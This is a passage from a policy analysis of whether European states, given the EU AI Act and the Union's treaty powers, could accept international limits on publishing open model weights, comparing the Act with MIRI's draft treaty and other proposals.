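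The main limit on the Union's power is national security, which Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves as the sole responsibility of each member state. The Court of Justice has held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security, so a treaty confined to public releases by companies could still be mostly a matter for the Union. Member states would have a larger role if the treaty also covered military models, required inspections of defence data centres or obliged governments to share intelligence about secret training runs.

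The Union and its member states might then have to sign together, in a "mixed agreement". Each state would ratify it under its own constitution, so one national parliament could hold up the whole agreement. Most of the EU's trade agreement with Canada, for example, has applied provisionally since 2017, but several member states had still not ratified it eight years later.

Governments could also frame a limit on publishing model weights as arms control. EU members joined the Chemical Weapons Convention individually, and the EU itself is not a party. If an AI treaty's main purpose were foreign and security policy, the Council would usually have to decide unanimously, so any government could veto it. The same limit could therefore need unanimity if it were treated as a security measure, but only a qualified majority if it were an internal market rule.

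A treaty the EU concludes binds its institutions and member states under Article 216(2). To apply a permit requirement to developers, Parliament and the Council would almost certainly also have to amend the AI Act, and developers could lobby them again. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, but it can't use that power to replace the duty to notify with a permit requirement.

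The United Kingdom would decide separately. Its government negotiates and signs treaties, and normally lays them before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. Parliament would also have to pass a law before a new release limit could bind British developers.

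## Which international release conditions might European states accept?

European states could probably accept an international agreement that made developers give notice of very large training runs, document their models and test them before publishing the weights. The AI Act already requires all of this for models with systemic risk. A permit requirement or a ban on publication would be new, since the Act doesn't ban open release at any level of compute. No European government appears to have taken a public position on either, so the evidence about what they would accept is indirect.

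### From notice to prohibition

| Release condition | In the AI Act? | How far the Act goes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Yes | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| Documentation for an authority | Yes | For every model with systemic risk, whatever its licence |
| Evaluation by the developer before release | Yes | The developer runs or commissions the tests |
| No release if the model fails the developer's own criteria | In part | Only in the voluntary Code of Practice |
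| An authority can restrict a particular model | In part | The Commission can, but before release only if the developer seems to have broken the rules |
| Prior approval | No | The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer |
| Prohibition above a threshold | No | The threshold triggers duties only |
| Duties on hosts | No | Other EU laws require hosts to act on illegal content |

The first seven conditions run roughly from mild to strict. Governments could add duties on hosts to any of them. A host such as Hugging Face might only have to ask whether the developer has notified a regulator, or it might have to refuse every model above a limit.

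Even a mild condition can be harder to accept in a treaty than in the Act. Under the Act, Mistral sends any notice of a large training run to the Commission. If a treaty required regulators to exchange these notices, American and Chinese officials could learn of Mistral's plans months in advance. Mistral would have good reason to object, even though Article 78 of the Act already allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements. Through the exchange, the Commission would also learn about foreign training runs that it can't observe today.

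A requirement to test models before release should be easier to agree on. American and Chinese developers already have to test their largest models if they supply them in the EU. A treaty requiring the same tests everywhere would add little work for European companies, and it would stop their rivals from avoiding the tests by excluding the EU from a licence.

A rule against releasing models that fail the developer's own criteria also has some support in Europe. Mistral and other companies promised something similar at the 2024 Seoul summit. Criteria set jointly by governments would be a much larger step, and no summit since then has produced any.

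European states have given the Commission power to restrict individual models, so they might agree that every country should have a regulator with that power. It would be harder to persuade them to enforce another country's decisions. After the Fable 5 cutoff, a French government would be unlikely to welcome an order from Washington to take a French model off European download sites.

Prior approval is common elsewhere in EU law, which requires authorisation before a new medicine or pesticide can be sold. But medicines regulators have decades of experience with clinical trials, and there is no agreed test for whether a model's weights are safe to publish. The AI Office would also have to work faster, since it was still analysing the replies to its first information requests after more than ten weeks.

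Permits could also favour large companies. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, a commentary on Anthropic's American proposal, argues that such thresholds create a "permissioned frontier". Established laboratories already pay for lawyers, evaluators and safety teams, so requiring them by law gives these laboratories an advantage over newcomers. Customers who use cheap open models then have to wait longer for them. Such a rule would put Mistral at a disadvantage, because it trains models large enough to need a permit but has far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic.

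Whether Europe could accept a ban on publishing models above a compute threshold depends mostly on where the threshold is set. A ban on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would probably cover no open model as of autumn 2026. The 3,800 chips that Mistral used for Large 4 would take about eight months at 50% utilisation to perform that much computation. Governments could agree to this ban while giving up little immediately, much as they agreed to the systemic-risk exception when it applied to no published model. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover Kimi K3 and possibly Large 4.

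### A treaty that limits training

Some proposals would stop large open models before anyone trained them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause human extinction. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades.

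Under the draft, anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without oversight. Above that, a developer would have to submit its code, training data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, except for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

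| | AI Act | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^22 FLOP |
| Permission to train | Never needed | Needed from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP |
| Ban on training | None | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | Allowed; a modifier takes on duties above about a third of the original compute | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Publishing weights | Allowed | No separate ban |
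| Verification | Providers' reports, Commission evaluations | Inspectors in data centres, registers of chips, interviews with researchers |

The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the Act's systemic-risk threshold. It would rule out several European projects as well as the largest American and Chinese ones. Switzerland's Apertus used about six times the compute the limit allows. Spain's ALIA, with 40 billion parameters, would reach the limit after about four trillion training tokens.

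No article in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans publishing weights. They count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones already published. Their draft instead restricts further training of these models. Under the limits on training, a company could still publish the weights of a closed model it trained before the treaty, although the coalition might treat this as sharing prohibited research.

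The limits on further training would leave existing open models fairly easy to misuse. The small fine-tuning run from the earlier example could remove a model's refusals using less than a thousandth of the compute at which monitoring starts. The draft is designed to prevent more capable models, so it does much less about the misuse of current ones.

Verification would be far more intrusive than under the Act. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities and register it within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for illegal training. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show how the larger clusters were being used.

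### Who would decide for Europe

European governments might object even more to how this treaty would be run than to its limits. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would make the main decisions. Other countries could propose amendments, but only the executive council could adopt them. This would fit poorly with EU procedure, in which the Council of the EU authorises treaties and the European Parliament often has to consent.

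Suppose a Spanish university wanted to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens. That takes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the Act's systemic-risk threshold. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run. The treaty's technical body would also pass everything it received to the two governments, and every European supercomputer would count as a cluster that needed monitoring.

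Europe would have some bargaining power, though. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might admit countries with particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands would have such leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It would also have a reason to want a seat, since under the draft ASML would need the council's unanimous approval to sell these machines even to other members of the treaty.

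Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty, and the draft treaty allows sabotage or military strikes as a last resort against any state that seems to be building superintelligence. A European government might therefore sign a treaty it disliked because Washington and Beijing had left it no good alternative. We can't tell from the Act how governments would respond to such pressure, although France's vote for the Act in 2024, after Germany had dropped its opposition, suggests that the prospect of isolation can influence a government's decision.

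Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist and describe a gradual route to it. Early on, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs and releases above agreed thresholds. They also suggest the two countries develop standards for open weights and for testing models that could help with biological and similar weapons. Europe could join measures like these without much change to the Act.

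MIRI's researchers disagree with stopping there. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that governments may prefer smaller steps that keep the option of a shutdown open. It advises against that approach on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

### Other designs for a treaty

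*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) predates the final text of the AI Act and borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. Its main provision is a global ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. Countries would also test emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate to create an agency to enforce the ban. Like MIRI's draft, the treaty would prevent large open models by banning their training.

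*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions. Developers would need licences for models above a certain size, and cloud companies would have to be able to shut models down. Open release would be hard to reconcile with this system because nobody could shut down the downloaded copies.

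*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) makes a milder proposal that is closer to the Act. After reviewing earlier plans, it recommends a treaty that would require "rigorous oversight" of development above a compute threshold. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the treaty would require audits of both models and information security. European developers of systemic-risk models already have to evaluate and secure them. The main change for Europe would be outside checks that developers couldn't replace with their own.

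These proposals and the European debate also differ on how a threshold should change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, if a treaty banned publishing models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and kept that limit for two years, developers could then publish models as capable as one that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. Governments would have to lower the limit regularly to stop the capability of publishable models from rising. EU governments have instead urged the Commission to update the Act's threshold as more models exceed it.

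Both approaches suit their purposes. The Act covers whichever models are the most advanced, while a treaty against dangerous capabilities has to cover a model for as long as it can do serious damage. Europe's support for the Act's threshold is therefore poor evidence that it would support a limit that falls every year.

### Restricting who can download a model

A European proposal offers something between open release and prohibition. Özcan and colleagues want developers to choose how to release a model according to how safe they can show it to be. Their options are:

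- **Open release**, which they think is still appropriate for most models.
- **Verified access**, in which only approved researchers can download the weights. They compare this to UK Biobank, which gives health data to vetted scientists.
- **A sandbox**, where people can experiment with the model without getting the weights.
- **No release**, if the developer can't make any of the other options safe.

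The proposed scheme sets no compute threshold. State-backed AI safety institutes would develop the tests and risk limits, with advice from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Developers wouldn't have to withdraw existing models, and better safeguards could later allow more open release.

The Act already lets developers use any of these options. Under this scheme, common standards would determine which one a developer should use. That is stricter than the Code of Practice, which lets each signatory define its own acceptable risk, but it needn't involve a permit. The scheme could also be an intermediate stage in a treaty, since governments could first agree on the tests and decide later whether to make the results binding.

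Limiting downloads to approved researchers would disqualify a model from the Act's open-source exemption, but models with systemic risk are already excluded from it. The Act therefore doesn't discourage developers from restricting downloads of the models that most worry Özcan and colleagues.

Leaks are a bigger problem. In early 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Verified access would slow a model's spread and exclude careless users, but a determined attacker would need only one researcher to leak it. A government that considers a model too dangerous for the public to download should probably not let hundreds of laboratories download it either.

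Tests can also miss what a model will be able to do later. A comment on *We have no plan for preventing loss of control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published in July 2024. By February 2025, people could cheaply fine-tune the model on about 1,000 worked examples to make it reason at length before answering. Nobody could have tested for this when the weights were published. The commenter concludes that limits on open weights should depend on training compute rather than on the capabilities a model shows at release.

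That argument supports a compute limit as a backstop, but a low limit would also ban many harmless models. Governments that had to satisfy both Mistral and their security services would more likely require tests for models above a compute threshold and set release conditions based on the results.

### One model under three sets of rules

The company in the earlier timeline trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to publish the weights on 1 July 2027. Under the Act, it can publish that day if it finds the risks acceptable, without waiting for the AI Office to reply.

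Now suppose a treaty requires a regulator's approval before publication and gives the regulator 90 days to decide. The company finishes its tests in mid-June, so it may have to wait until mid-September. That is a long delay for an AI company, given how much Mistral says it improved Large 4 in the three weeks after the preview. If the company kept improving its model during the wait, the regulator would need a rule for when a new version requires a new application.

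The regulator could also refuse a release, for instance because people could easily remove the model's safeguards. The company could then sell hosted access or develop a safer version. If the regulator were the AI Office, the decision would stay in Europe, and the company could challenge it in the EU courts. If an international council decided, European governments would have to accept that foreign officials could block a European release.

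If a treaty banned publishing models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the company would know before training that it could not publish the planned model. It could still train the model and use it only in its own service, or use less than a third of the planned compute and publish the result. It could also distil the large model into a smaller one and publish that legally, unless the treaty counted compute more strictly than the Commission does.

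Measurement would also matter more in a treaty with a ban. The 30% margin of error that the Commission allows can affect which duties a developer has under the Act, but under a ban it could determine whether the release was legal.

MIRI's draft would prohibit the company's planned training run, which is 30 times the draft's limit, so the company would have no model to host or publish.

| European interest | AI Act | Approval before release | Ban on release above 10^25 FLOP |
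|---|---|---|---|
| Developers such as Mistral | Pay for tests and reports | Also face delay and possible refusal | Can host large models but not publish them |
| Companies that run open models on their own servers | Can use European and foreign models | Get large models later, after an official check | Keep old models but get no new large ones |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | Little change | Depends on who can refuse a release | More reliance on hosted models, mostly American |
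| Security services | Get information but can't recall copies | Can stop a dangerous release | Fewer powerful models for attackers, and for defenders without hosted access |
| Universities and public projects | Few duties below the threshold | Little change if the limit is high | Little change if the limit is high |

These interests differ between countries. France has a developer near the threshold, while most EU members have only companies and public bodies that use other people's models. Those members may still resist a ban, because it would deprive their companies of new Chinese models, which some firms treat as insurance in case they lose access to American ones. Requiring approval before release would preserve more of these interests than a ban, provided that the regulator was European and approved most models quickly.

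### The Act as a minimum that Europe could exceed

There appears to be no published argument about what the Act implies for a treaty on open weights. Three interpretations seem plausible, each an inference from the record. The most hopeful for supporters of limits is that the Act sets a minimum, meaning that European states have accepted that openness doesn't excuse a developer from managing serious risks, and that they could go further if the risks grew.

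The best evidence of what European states might accept is what happened after the Act passed. In 2025, the Code of Practice added a commitment not to release a model with unacceptable risks. In August 2026, an implementing regulation gave the Commission a procedure for stopping a release in an emergency. National representatives vote on such regulations in a committee and can block them by qualified majority, so most governments were at least willing to let this one through. The Digital Omnibus had left the duties for large open models unchanged. European release conditions have thus become stricter while the EU was relaxing other parts of the Act.

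The Act could also serve as a precedent. Scher and colleagues use earlier agreements as evidence that a mechanism is politically and practically feasible, but warn that a precedent doesn't prove the mechanism would work. They cite the Act as a precedent for protecting whistleblowers. By the same reasoning, it is a precedent for compute thresholds and mandatory notice, though not for a ban.

These steps have required little of governments, so they are weak evidence of what European states would accept. The Code is voluntary, the Commission isn't known to have used the emergency procedure, and no published open model met the Act's threshold at first. Governments agreed to treat open and closed models equally, but they could still want companies to publish as many powerful models as possible.

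### The Act as the most Europe would bear

The opposite interpretation is that the Act is the strictest rule that governments with open-model companies would tolerate. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for any foundation model. France still thought the threshold too low in January 2024, before Mistral had a model near it. Since then, Mistral has probably reached the threshold, and the Fable 5 cutoff has given European companies another reason to want weights that nobody can switch off. A stricter rule would therefore harm them more now than in 2023.

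There is also an argument of principle for going no further. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that rules made in the name of safety can concentrate power. If the law keeps strong models from the public, groups with enormous resources can still train their own and unscrupulous groups can steal them, which leaves everyone else less able to defend themselves. A European government that worries about dependence on American companies could easily adopt this argument.

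But governments don't always keep to the limits they announce. The same three governments voted for binding duties less than three months after rejecting them. They had objected partly on competition grounds, and that objection would be weaker against a treaty that also bound American and Chinese companies. Macron's wish to keep advanced models from authoritarian governments also suggests he might accept limits that the Act doesn't contain.

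### The Act as weak evidence either way

The remaining possibility is that the EU's market rule is weak evidence of what European states would accept in a security agreement. Suppose the EU alone had banned the release of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Mistral might have had to keep Large 4 closed, while criminals and European companies could still have downloaded Kimi K3 from China. The ban would have hurt Europe most and given it almost no added security. A government could sensibly oppose that ban and still support a treaty under which China and the United States also stopped publishing such models.

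Reciprocity could also make governments less willing to agree. The Act lets European companies use foreign open models that meet its conditions, while an effective treaty would end the supply of new open models above the limit. Governments did not have to weigh that loss when they negotiated the Act. The differences between a domestic law and a treaty could therefore make governments either more or less willing to agree, and the Act does not show which effect is larger.

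Europe's record in arms control is better evidence than the Act of whether European states would accept inspections. EU members let international inspectors into their nuclear and chemical plants because they want other countries to do the same, which shows they are willing to accept intrusive checks in return for security. But governments may not consider open models comparable to nuclear material, and MIRI's draft would place ordinary commercial data centres under continuous supervision.

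This interpretation goes too far if it dismisses the Act altogether. Parliament and the Council would probably turn much of a treaty on publication into EU law, and the same companies would lobby them. The Act is fairly strong evidence on whether European states would accept notice, documentation and testing requirements, since governments would be asking foreign developers to do in their own countries what European ones already do. It is much weaker evidence on prior approval or a ban, because no government had to vote for or against either.
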